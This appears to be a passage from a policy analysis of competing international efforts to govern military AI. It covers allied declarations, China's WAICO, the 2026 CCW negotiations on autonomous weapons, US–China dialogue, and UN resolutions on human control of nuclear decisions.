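A security dilemma arises when one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour cannot be sure the purpose is defensive, and the neighbour arms in reply. Both can end up less safe even though neither wanted a war. The problem is worst when the same equipment serves for attack and defence, as most military AI does; software that finds armoured vehicles, for example, will find them whether they are invading or retreating.

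Allied norms help harden blocs by making allied forces more interoperable. The allies see common logs and test reports as a way to reduce mistakes. A Chinese officer planning for a war over Taiwan would see that American, Japanese and Australian forces could fight more like a single force, and would have to prepare for what that force could do, whatever its governments say they intend. Beijing expresses this worry in its UN submission, urging states not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI or undermine "the legitimate security interests of others".

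The game of restraint described earlier can show the effect. In that game, an army gained by testing its targeting tool before fielding it only if it thought its rival was at least 2/3 likely to do the same. Suppose the rival's alliance becomes so well integrated that being caught without a working tool is now worth −1 to the army, instead of 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival tests, testing is now worth 4*p* − (1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 1, while refusing is still worth 2 + *p*. The threshold rises to 3/4 because falling behind the allies has become more dangerous, even though they have broken no promise. An army that put the chance at 70% would have tested before, but now it fields the tool at once.

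Norms seem to be responsible for only part of this. The Declaration contains nothing about linking weapons or sharing targets, and its endorsers include Malawi, which nobody expects to fight in the Taiwan Strait. The alarming integration comes from purchases such as Maven, and no public evidence shows that NATO's principles shaped that purchase. Allies could also connect their forces without any rules on testing or human responsibility, which would probably frighten a rival more. The argument that norms harden blocs applies best to test results and technical standards that allies share only with one another, because these make the alliance more effective while giving outsiders little information.

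### The institutions China is building

China's Global AI Governance Initiative is a statement of principles with no members. In it, Beijing supports UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI, as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* by MIRI, a US research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The Initiative also calls on all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI. It does not set out practical steps like those in the Declaration, such as legal reviews or tests for each use.

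Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, while warning of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On 9 November, a Chinese government spokesman put the number of founding members at 38, according to 曹 and 孙's report for the state news agency, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*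 (2026). China had just become the first to ratify the agreement.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, points out that Article 3 of the agreement confines WAICO to civilian AI, so WAICO does not compete directly with the Declaration or REAIM. It could still affect military AI indirectly, because one of its functions is to coordinate technical standards, and armies use many of the same chips and models as companies. Magliveras also notes an odd result of the rules. The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, and with three members, two would make a quorum and a single vote could carry a decision. As of early November, the agreement needed two more ratifications.

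Chinese wording now spreads much as the Pentagon's did. WAICO's members will coordinate "development strategies, governance rules and technical standards". Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* shows almost the same list in a text of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

The United States also leads a group, Pax Silica. According to Tanner and Kerry's briefing, it was launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths. Ten new partners joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, and Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement.

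| Arrangement | Started by | Support | Does it cover military AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | United States | About 60 endorsing states | Yes, in ten measures |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | China | No formal membership | Yes, in a general appeal |
| Pax Silica, 2025 | United States | 24 signatories by June 2026 | No, it concerns supply chains |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | Spain, with the Netherlands and South Korea | 35 endorsing states at the summit, 45 on Spain's later list | Yes, in detailed recommendations |
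| WAICO, 2026 | China | 38 founding members by November 2026 | No, its treaty limits it to civilian uses |

The newest rival institutions deal with trade, technology and development. If allied military norms had provoked China into building a counterpart, that counterpart would probably deal with military AI.

### Countries that belong to both

Defenders of the allied texts reply that no state is excluded. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) notes that the Declaration's endorsers include Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic. Pakistan, which buys most of its imported weapons from China, endorsed the A Coruña text in 2026. But openness is weak evidence of neutrality, since WAICO is also open to every state and few people in Washington would call it neutral for that reason.

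How countries use the openness is better evidence, and three governments have behaved as though they did not have to choose a side. Pakistan and Kenya endorsed the A Coruña text and then became founding members of WAICO. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. China has made this easy. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026) says that WAICO members remain free to cooperate with others and that the organisation will not impose unnecessary limits on their AI development.

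States outside the alliances have complaints that are not simply China's. UN Secretary-General António Guterres voiced one at the WAICO launch, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). That criticism applies to a Chinese-led club as well as to an American one. The first international talks on military AI took place in groups outside the UN, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. When the General Assembly took up the subject in 2024, it resolved to "bridge divides between countries".

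Many developing countries also want practical help. In consultations before the UN's civilian AI dialogue in July 2026, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. An organisation that promises training and technology appeals to these countries, whatever they think of its founder.

Many of these states find voluntary norms on autonomous weapons too weak. A week after the Hague summit, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and called for a binding treaty. They objected that the allied approach did too little to constrain powerful armies, including China's.

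### Would the camps have formed anyway?

The main divisions are older than the Declaration, which was published in February 2023, so it could not have caused them. The dispute over Taiwan dates from 1949, and the chip controls from October 2022. In that same month, President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress to speed up the development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces", as Yuan (2026) recounts. At the start of 2023, *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* (朱, 乔 and 苏, 2023) described coalitions that states had already formed in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The clearest split it found was between developed countries led by the United States and a group of thirteen developing countries. Critics could argue that the hardening began with NATO's principles of 2021, but the United States had already restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019.

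Without allied norms, the United States and China would almost certainly still be in opposing camps. The norms may still have brought military AI into an existing rivalry and pressed undecided countries to take sides. Testing this weaker claim requires cases where either the norms or the rivalry is present without the other.

One test is whether a government supports a measure in a UN resolution but rejects the same measure in an allied text. If it does, it is probably objecting to the sponsor rather than the content. The evidence would be stronger if Chinese officials cited allied norms in budgets or internal papers as the reason for a new weapon or institution. Public speeches are weaker evidence because Beijing gains by blaming its rivals.

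Undecided countries offer another test, but it is easy to misread because the countries the allies lobby may already vote with the United States more often than the rest. For example, the allies might lobby 20 undecided countries to endorse a text and leave 20 others alone. Over the next three years, the lobbied group might go from voting with the United States 60% of the time to 70%, and the other group from 40% to 50%. The lobbied group would finish 20 points ahead, but it also started 20 points ahead, so the norm would have had no visible effect. If the lobbied group had reached 80% instead, the extra 10 points would suggest that the text had helped to sort countries into camps.

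The American retreat provides a rough test of whether US-led norms were driving the division. If they were, the division should have eased after the Declaration's meetings stopped in 2025. Instead, China declined the A Coruña text in February 2026, although the United States no longer backed it, and Pax Silica and WAICO grew within weeks of each other that summer. This suggests that the norms were more a symptom than a cause. The test is far from clean, because Washington was becoming less willing to cooperate on AI at the UN during the same period. *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements*, from the Israeli science news site Hayadan, offers a simpler explanation for the poor result at A Coruña: governments feared losing a military advantage. That fear would keep a state away whoever had written the text.

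China endorsed the Hague summit's text four months after the United States imposed the chip controls, when relations were already very bad, which is hard to explain by rivalry alone. By the Seoul summit in September 2024, China was no longer willing to endorse the text. Between the summits, the text had become more specific, the United States had tightened its chip controls, and the Declaration had gained more than 50 endorsers without China. Any of these three changes could have changed Beijing's mind.

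## The case for binding rules for all, or for direct deals between rivals

Some people who want limits on military AI think that allies should not have gone first. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Austria, Stop Killer Robots and many other governments and campaigners want all states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Others, including security specialists in the United States and China, want the two countries to deal with each other directly, because each can change the other's incentives in ways that Canada or Portugal cannot.

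### Why a treaty and not a declaration

Treaty advocates complain that allied soft law lacks force. No endorsing state broke a legal obligation when the Political Declaration's meetings stopped in 2025. A protocol to the CCW would bind later governments too, unless they formally withdrew. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, New Zealand's delegate argued that a binding instrument would set common obligations and provide a "durable framework", and Austria's delegate warned that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, automatic transcript).

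The advocates also think that voluntary texts let major powers claim progress while avoiding firmer limits. A defence minister who is asked why the government opposes a treaty can point to a declaration. This probably happens, but its effect is hard to judge. The United States opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons for years before it wrote the Declaration, and nobody can show that it would have accepted binding rules if it had no voluntary ones to offer.

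The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* cites blinding lasers as a precedent for acting early. States banned them in a CCW protocol in 1995, before any army had used them widely. The comparison is weaker than it was a decade ago, because autonomous weapons are, in the ICRC's own words, "already a reality". Blinding lasers also had a narrow use and armies could easily do without them, whereas autonomy can improve almost any weapon.

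A treaty of this kind would not cover a lot of military AI, including software like Maven that recommends targets to a person, unless the drafters widened its scope. A government can therefore want both a treaty and a declaration, as Austria evidently did.

### Bans on some weapons, limits on the rest

Most treaty advocates support a two-tier design that would prohibit certain autonomous weapons and restrict how armed forces use the others. The ICRC wants the prohibition to cover weapons that target people and weapons that behave unpredictably. The restrictions could limit the types of target a weapon may attack and where and for how long it operates, and could require that a person be able to step in.

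A drone that searched a town for anyone carrying a rifle would fall under the ICRC's proposed ban because it targets people. The ban might also cover a weapon that kept learning after its release, if its users could no longer predict what it would attack. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would remain legal, but the crew might have to restrict it to missiles, switch it on only when they expected an attack, and keep a way to stop it.

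Governments that support two tiers do not all agree on what to ban. Some want to ban whole classes of weapon, as the ICRC does. Others would ban only weapons that humanitarian law already forbids, such as those that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. That would clarify the law but take few options away from a law-abiding army. The difference showed at the September meeting, where France's delegate said the expert group's report confirmed the two-tier approach and Cuba's delegate regretted that the report left it out.

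### What the expert group agreed in September

In 2023 the CCW's parties told their expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same draft. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced the draft in 2024 and revised it over the rest of the group's 30 days of formal meetings. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that Brazil, speaking for 42 states in September 2025, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states agreed.

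The final report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirms that humanitarian law applies, and calls for control and human judgment to ensure that armed forces comply with it. It also lists ways to reduce risk and keep people accountable. But the group cut a lot to reach consensus. Brazil's delegate complained that it had dropped references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which had been in every earlier version, and had weakened the language on prohibitions. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement for a person to authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets, and Ireland regretted the loss of legal reviews for modified weapons. Austria attributed many of the changes to "a few delegations at last minute".

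Reliability and traceability are both among NATO's six principles, which the United States still accepts. The September report is weaker than those principles on both points, as supporters of starting with allies would predict. But China, Russia and the United States all accepted the report, and no allied text since the Hague summit has had the support of more than one of them.

### Where governments stood before the conference

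US allies had been divided for at least a year. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the British campaign group Article 36, counts France, Germany and 12 other NATO members among the 42 states that were ready to negotiate in 2025. The United Kingdom did not join them, and its working paper two months later, United Kingdom (2025), described the expert group's talks under the existing mandate as "constructive and detailed".

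The UN transcripts record what governments wanted in September 2026, two months before the conference.

| Government | What it asked for | Did it call for treaty negotiations? |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | A mandate to negotiate, leading to a protocol | Yes |
| France | A new mandate that all could accept | It was open to negotiating "a future instrument" |
| Germany | A new mandate to advance work on "a meaningful instrument" | Not explicitly |
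| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support that preserved the consensus | No |
| China | New rules within the CCW and a "mutually acceptable" mandate | Not explicitly |
| United States | Several more years of work, mainly on how existing law applies | No |
| Russia | More discussion | No, it saw no convincing case for new restrictions |

China's delegate hoped that the conference would agree on a mandate "through consensus-based negotiations". These negotiations would be about the mandate itself, and the delegate did not say whether it should lead to a treaty. In the United Nations transcript of the previous day's general statements, China favours new rules for emerging technologies, again without specifying whether they should be binding. This was friendlier to regulation than Russia's statement, but it committed Beijing to very little.

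France had become more flexible since 2025 and Germany less explicit, perhaps because both expected a demand for a treaty to fail. Other NATO members went further. Norway asked for a mandate to negotiate, and Belgium later helped propose one. Japan and South Korea, both US allies, wanted the talks to continue with all the major military powers involved but did not call for a treaty.

Ukraine's position is the hardest to establish. In November 2025 it joined the EU and seven other states in submitting a paper, European Union (2025), which calls the CCW an essential part of humanitarian law. But a state can support the convention without wanting a new protocol to it. Ukraine relies on drones to hold off a larger army, so it has reason to be wary of early bans, although it would also gain if a treaty restrained Russia.

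### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority of participating states supported the proposal early in the week, and about a dozen would have accepted a one-year deadline.

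The campaign Stop Killer Robots published a count titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Either way, they far outnumbered the 60 or so states that had endorsed the Political Declaration.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the week and traces how the proposal changed.

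| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | To negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | To negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A plain protocol, then an instrument that states would presume to be a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
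| About 2:00 on Saturday | To "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By Friday afternoon, few delegates seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that Russia repeatedly raised objections and proposed small amendments, and that Russian and American delegates huddled around the Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, as the original deadline approached. Russia then reportedly rejected the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the majority gave up both.

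The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument. JURIST reports that the group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. A single state can prevent the group from recommending a treaty, and a later meeting of the parties can reject one even if the group recommends it.

A mandate to "elaborate" a text can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the finished treaty five years later. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention. The Geneva text doesn't specify a legal form or promise any prohibitions, and those omissions matter more than the verb.

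Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for international law on these weapons, so the American and Russian roles are worth separating. By Løvold's own account, nearly all the objections on the last night came from Russia. Russia objected that existing law was enough, while the United States, according to JURIST, preferred voluntary norms. In September the Americans had offered more annual sessions, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law, which suggests they did not simply want the talks to fail. Still, CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak agreement to American, Russian and Israeli opposition together, and Washington was closer to Moscow than to Brussels or Oslo on a treaty mandate.

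Officials and campaigners judged the result very differently. The Swiss government called it a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that one could see the glass as half full or half empty, ABC News reported. The more hopeful view depends on what the expert group does next. In September an ICRC delegate had already argued that the group had done its job and that the only sensible next step was a treaty.

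### The veto and the ways around it

Supporters of starting with allies can reply that Geneva shows why they did not wait for everyone. In the earlier example of eleven states ranked by strictness, a majority vote produced the limit that the middle state preferred. If all eleven must agree, and each is free to act as it likes if they don't, the least strict state sets the limit because it can refuse anything tighter. In Geneva, the seven sponsors began the week near the strict end, and by Saturday morning the text had moved to whatever Russia would accept.

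Panama's delegate made a similar complaint in September about states using consensus "as a power of a veto", but wanted to change the procedure rather than give up on a treaty. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had pointed to another route through Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the 128 parties, at least 65, ask for a conference to negotiate a new protocol. The 98 states on the campaign's list could do this if enough of them are parties and are willing to anger the major powers. However, Russia could argue that it would still have a veto at the end, because Article 8 requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same way as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus.

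States could also leave the CCW and write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. In den Bosch warned in March 2026, in a Reuters report by Le Poidevin, that some might do so if the Geneva talks failed. The General Assembly is one option, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* points to wide support there, although voting for a resolution commits a state to much less than joining a treaty. South Africa, which wanted negotiations, cautioned against moving them because separate forums could deepen divisions. Singapore's delegate argued that a treaty without the states most capable of building these weapons would "hardly be considered effective".

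A breakaway treaty would also be minilateral. Its founders would be states that want strict rules, regardless of which side they might take in a war, and they would hope that others joined later. Treaty advocates who choose this route would therefore be following much the same strategy as the allies, but with firmer rules and probably fewer of the armies that matter most. They could reply that the allied route no longer includes those armies either, since the United States has declined the latest REAIM text.

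### Why Washington and Beijing might deal directly

The case for direct talks starts from rivals' incentives. In the harshest version of the earlier game of restraint, an army did best by fielding an untested tool, whatever its rival did. It scored 5 if it alone fielded the tool, 4 if both armies held back and 2 if neither did.

Repeated dealings can change that result. Suppose the two armies face the same choice repeatedly, and B shows restraint until A cheats but never afterwards. Let *w* be the chance that each round is followed by another. If A always shows restraint, it expects a total of 4/(1 − *w*). If A cheats from the start, it gets 5 in the first round and 2 in each later one, for an expected total of 5 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good for A when *w* is 1/3 or more. At *w* = 1/2, restraint is worth 8 and cheating 7.

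In this calculation, A keeps to the deal because cheating would lose it B's restraint, which only B can withdraw. Malawi's departure from the Political Declaration, for example, would give the People's Liberation Army no reason to test a drone more carefully. But the calculation assumes that B will notice cheating, which is difficult with software, and that A expects the rivalry to continue. If A thinks that one successful surprise could win a war, *w* falls towards zero and the deal fails when both sides most need it.

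Specialists in China and the United States share at least one fear, that fighting could become too fast for people to control. Scharre and Horowitz (2021) noted in a report for CNAS that Chinese scholars called this a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans called it "hyperwar". If either army handed decisions to machines to keep up, the other would have a reason to do the same, and a promise by only one of them would not remove that pressure.

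### What the two countries have discussed

Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* describes unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts on AI in national security, which the Washington think tank and a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened since 2019. Participants in these "Track II" talks do not represent their governments. According to Brookings (2025), they met in third countries, and online during the pandemic, and the teams stayed largely the same under two US administrations.

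The experts found early on that they lacked shared definitions, so each team wrote a glossary for the other to read. Suppose American officials took "human control" to mean that a person approves each strike, while Chinese officials took it to mean that a person sets the area in which a drone may find and attack targets. Both could sign the same sentence and then accuse each other of breaking it. Comparing the glossaries would reveal the difference before anyone signed.

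*Advancing human control of military AI*, published by Brookings in September 2026, presents proposals from an American and a Chinese author on steps the two countries could take around acceptable uses of AI in national security. It addresses whether an army should use AI for a task at all, a question the allied texts mostly leave open. An agreement about uses could, for instance, bar AI from ordering an attack on the satellites that warn the other side of a missile launch. Each government could want that rule for its own protection, whatever it thought of the other's testing methods.

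Official dealings have been narrower. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and their presidents agreed later that year that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Stokes (2025), a researcher at CNAS, urged Presidents Trump and Xi to bring other nuclear powers into that agreement and to have their officials work out how to implement and verify it. In 2026, American and Chinese officials both took part in the CCW talks. The United States proposed voluntary exchanges on legal practice there, which would have included China. But 126 other states are also parties to the convention, and an officer is unlikely to talk to a rival about a near-accident in front of them.

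### What allies could add to a bilateral deal

Defenders of the allied approach do not have to oppose any of this. They argue that rivals will need ideas that have already been tested when they eventually negotiate. Stokes notes that France and the United Kingdom have issued statements on nuclear control similar to the US–Chinese one, so a wider agreement would have something to build on. Negotiators could also draw on the A Coruña text for incident reports, legal reviews and crisis channels. Officials who had already used such procedures with allies would know which ones work.

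The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue suggests that rivals do not need to wait for this help. It began two years before NATO adopted its principles, and its experts developed their own vocabulary. Allied armies may have more to offer once negotiators turn to details that require more expertise, such as what a log should record or how quickly one side must answer a call about a stray drone.

A deal between two governments would also leave out Russia, which resisted new rules hardest in Geneva, and Israel, which already uses AI in war. Japan and South Korea might worry that Washington had accepted limits, without consulting them, on weapons meant to defend them. Allied consultations could reduce that worry, but they could also slow the talks and give Beijing another reason to complain of "small-circle" rules.

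The dispute between these positions turns on four questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. Have China and Russia taken up the content of the allied norms, in their words or in the conduct of their armed forces, even where they refused to sign?
2. When earlier arms and technology rules began among a few friendly states, did rivals later accept them, and what made them do so?
3. Do the states that wrote the military AI norms keep to them when doing so is costly?
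4. Do habits and institutions formed around military AI carry over to the safety of frontier AI, or do different companies, dangers and incentives prevent it?

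## Have China and Russia taken up the allied norms?

China already used much of the allied vocabulary before the Political Declaration existed, and it has since made one promise, on nuclear weapons, that resembles an allied one. Russia has accepted almost nothing beyond what states have agreed by consensus in the CCW. No public evidence shows that an allied text changed how either country's forces build, test or use AI, but such a change would be hard for outsiders to see.

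A government can take up a norm to different degrees. It can attend meetings where others discuss the norm, which requires little of it. It can vote for a nonbinding UN resolution that supports the norm. It can endorse a text in its own name, which lets others cite that text when criticizing it. Or it can do what the norm is meant to bring about, and change its doctrine or the conduct of its forces.

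| Grade | State | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attending | China | Hague summit, CCW talks | Seoul summit, CCW talks | CCW talks | A Coruña summit, UN exchange, CCW talks |
| Attending | Russia | CCW talks | CCW talks | CCW talks | UN exchange, CCW talks |
| Voting for the UN resolution on military AI | China | No resolution yet | Apparently in favour | Apparently in favour | Probably in favour |
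| Voting for the UN resolution on military AI | Russia | No resolution yet | Against | Against | Probably against |
| Endorsing | China | Hague text | Nuclear statement with the United States, but not the Seoul text | No new text | CCW experts' report, but not the A Coruña text |
| Endorsing | Russia | None | None | None | CCW experts' report |
| Changing doctrine or conduct | China | None traceable | None traceable | None traceable | None traceable |
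| Changing doctrine or conduct | Russia | None traceable | None traceable | None traceable | None traceable |

### Three resolutions at the General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea took the language of their REAIM summits to the UN in 2024. Resolution 79/239 affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and stresses the importance of "responsible application" (UN General Assembly, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, 2024). In the First Committee that November, 165 states voted for the draft and six abstained. The United Nations reported that only North Korea and Russia voted against. The United States voted in favour, and China apparently did too. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December.

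The Assembly adopted the second resolution, 80/58, on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China is on neither list, so it either voted in favour or missed the vote. The third resolution won 171 votes in the First Committee on 30 October 2026, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. The other 22 UN members opposed it, abstained or did not vote, and China is unlikely to be among them given its earlier votes.

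China has therefore probably voted repeatedly for the word "responsible", which a Beijing Daily reporter later gave as a reason for China to refuse the A Coruña text. The votes committed it to little, because the resolutions mainly call on governments to exchange views. China was also not among the main co-sponsors that Bruun and colleagues list for 2025. On the same day that it apparently supported the military AI resolution, it abstained on a separate one about autonomous weapons, which referred to "future negotiations". That resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Beijing seems to accept general language more readily than steps towards specific rules, much as it did at the REAIM summits. However, Poland and Turkey also abstained on the autonomous weapons text, so wariness about it was not limited to one camp.

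Russia rejected the norm. Its delegate complained that the 2025 draft promoted "an exclusively Western approach" and judged "responsible use" by criteria unknown to humanitarian law, such as whether AI is human-centred and trustworthy. According to the automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), Russia also objected to REAIM's place in the text, to a role for companies and campaigners, and to "exaggerating" the risks, arguing that AI in weapons could make mistakes less likely. Still, Russia is arguing against the allied norm inside the UN process rather than ignoring it, and its delegate pointed out that it had made a substantial contribution to the Secretary-General's report on military AI.

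Other governments also had doubts about the vocabulary. Iran called "responsible application" ambiguous and selective. Mexico voted for the resolution but objected that its sponsors had decided what "responsible" meant before the member states could agree on it, and that parts of the text reflected talks among small groups of like-minded countries. It also wanted clearer references to human control. China could have made each of these points, which suggests that allied authorship draws objections even from countries with no stake in the rivalry.

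The United States voted no for different reasons. Its delegate said that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", and warned that the resolution could lead to centralised control over a critical technology and over American forces. Washington argued that deciding AI's future at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation, and denied that human rights law was relevant to the subject. But the delegate praised American practice as the "gold standard", and pointed out that the US military had been the first to adopt ethical principles for AI and a policy on autonomy in weapons.

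The committee voted separately on 14 paragraphs, and those votes help distinguish the two objections. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by a disarmament group, lists the vote on the paragraph about responsible application as 148 to 2, with 7 abstentions. Russia and Iran had announced they would vote against it, so they were almost certainly the two opponents. The United States therefore seems not to have opposed the wording it had done so much to spread, even though it voted against the whole resolution.

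The US delegate also welcomed talks on military AI outside the UN. Three months later, the United States declined to endorse the text of the A Coruña summit, which was held outside the UN. China and Russia could reasonably conclude that Washington now objected to more than the forum.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland and Slovakia all co-sponsored the 2025 resolution that the United States opposed, but two months later all six were missing from Spain's list of states endorsing the A Coruña text. If they stayed off that list to avoid differing openly with Washington, they were being more cautious than when they co-sponsored the resolution.

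### The 2026 exchange and the new UN process

Resolution 80/58 provided for three days of informal exchanges, which the UN's disarmament office held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. China's disarmament ambassador and a Russian representative both spoke there. The United States, which wrote the Political Declaration, did not attend.

Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to any binding measures. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Many participants feared that faster decisions would leave too little time for human judgment, and several warned about AI in the command of nuclear forces. The participants reached no consensus on what to do, but largely agreed that more consultations would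 help, and South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked governments to bring follow-up ideas to the General Assembly in the autumn.

The result was the "structured dialogue" in the resolution of October 2026. The same month, the UN research institute UNIDIR announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies, academics and others. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. The forum is part of a new UNIDIR centre on AI, peace and security, which Geiss said had received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Funding a research centre goes a little further than attending a meeting and keeps open a place where the five can talk, but it does not commit any of them to a rule.

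Russia has meanwhile been writing its own UN text. *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that the Assembly's economic committee adopted a Russian draft in November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The draft opposes a monopoly on AI by a few countries or companies and calls for wider access for developing countries, but it excludes military uses. Russia could have used it to propose its own standard for military AI, as critics of the allied texts would expect of a rival, but it evidently prefers having no new rules in that field to writing them itself.

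### Human control over nuclear weapons

The norm that most plausibly spread from the allies to a rival is that people, not machines, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France committed in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The first version of the Political Declaration, in February 2023, asked all states to do the same.

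The United States then removed the line before publishing the final Declaration that November. Some governments without nuclear weapons may have disliked a sentence that treated using them as a sovereign decision. The removal left the main US-led text on military AI without the norm that Washington most wanted its rivals to accept, and American officials pursued it separately. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said publicly that the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia.

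In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Only two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul summit's text, which included a nuclear clause close to the 2022 wording. Russia appears to have made no equivalent promise.

The texts do not all protect the same thing.

| Text | Who accepted it | What people must control |
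|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, 2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use |
| First version of the Political Declaration, February 2023 | The United States proposed it to all states | The same |
| Final Political Declaration, November 2023 | About 60 states | No nuclear clause |
| Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | 61 states, not including China | Much the same as in 2022 |
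| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |

China accepted the part of the norm that leaves it free to automate most of its warning system. Suppose an AI system combines radar and satellite data and reports incoming missiles, and a president with eight minutes to respond trusts the report and orders a launch. This satisfies the Biden–Xi statement, because a person made the decision. The 2022 promise would also require a person to be involved in assessing the warning, because that assessment is an action critical to informing the decision.

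In December 2025 the Assembly went further with Resolution 80/23, which demanded that "human control and oversight" be maintained over nuclear command systems, including any that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against. China, India and Pakistan did not support the text either, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states did. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, calls it the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command.

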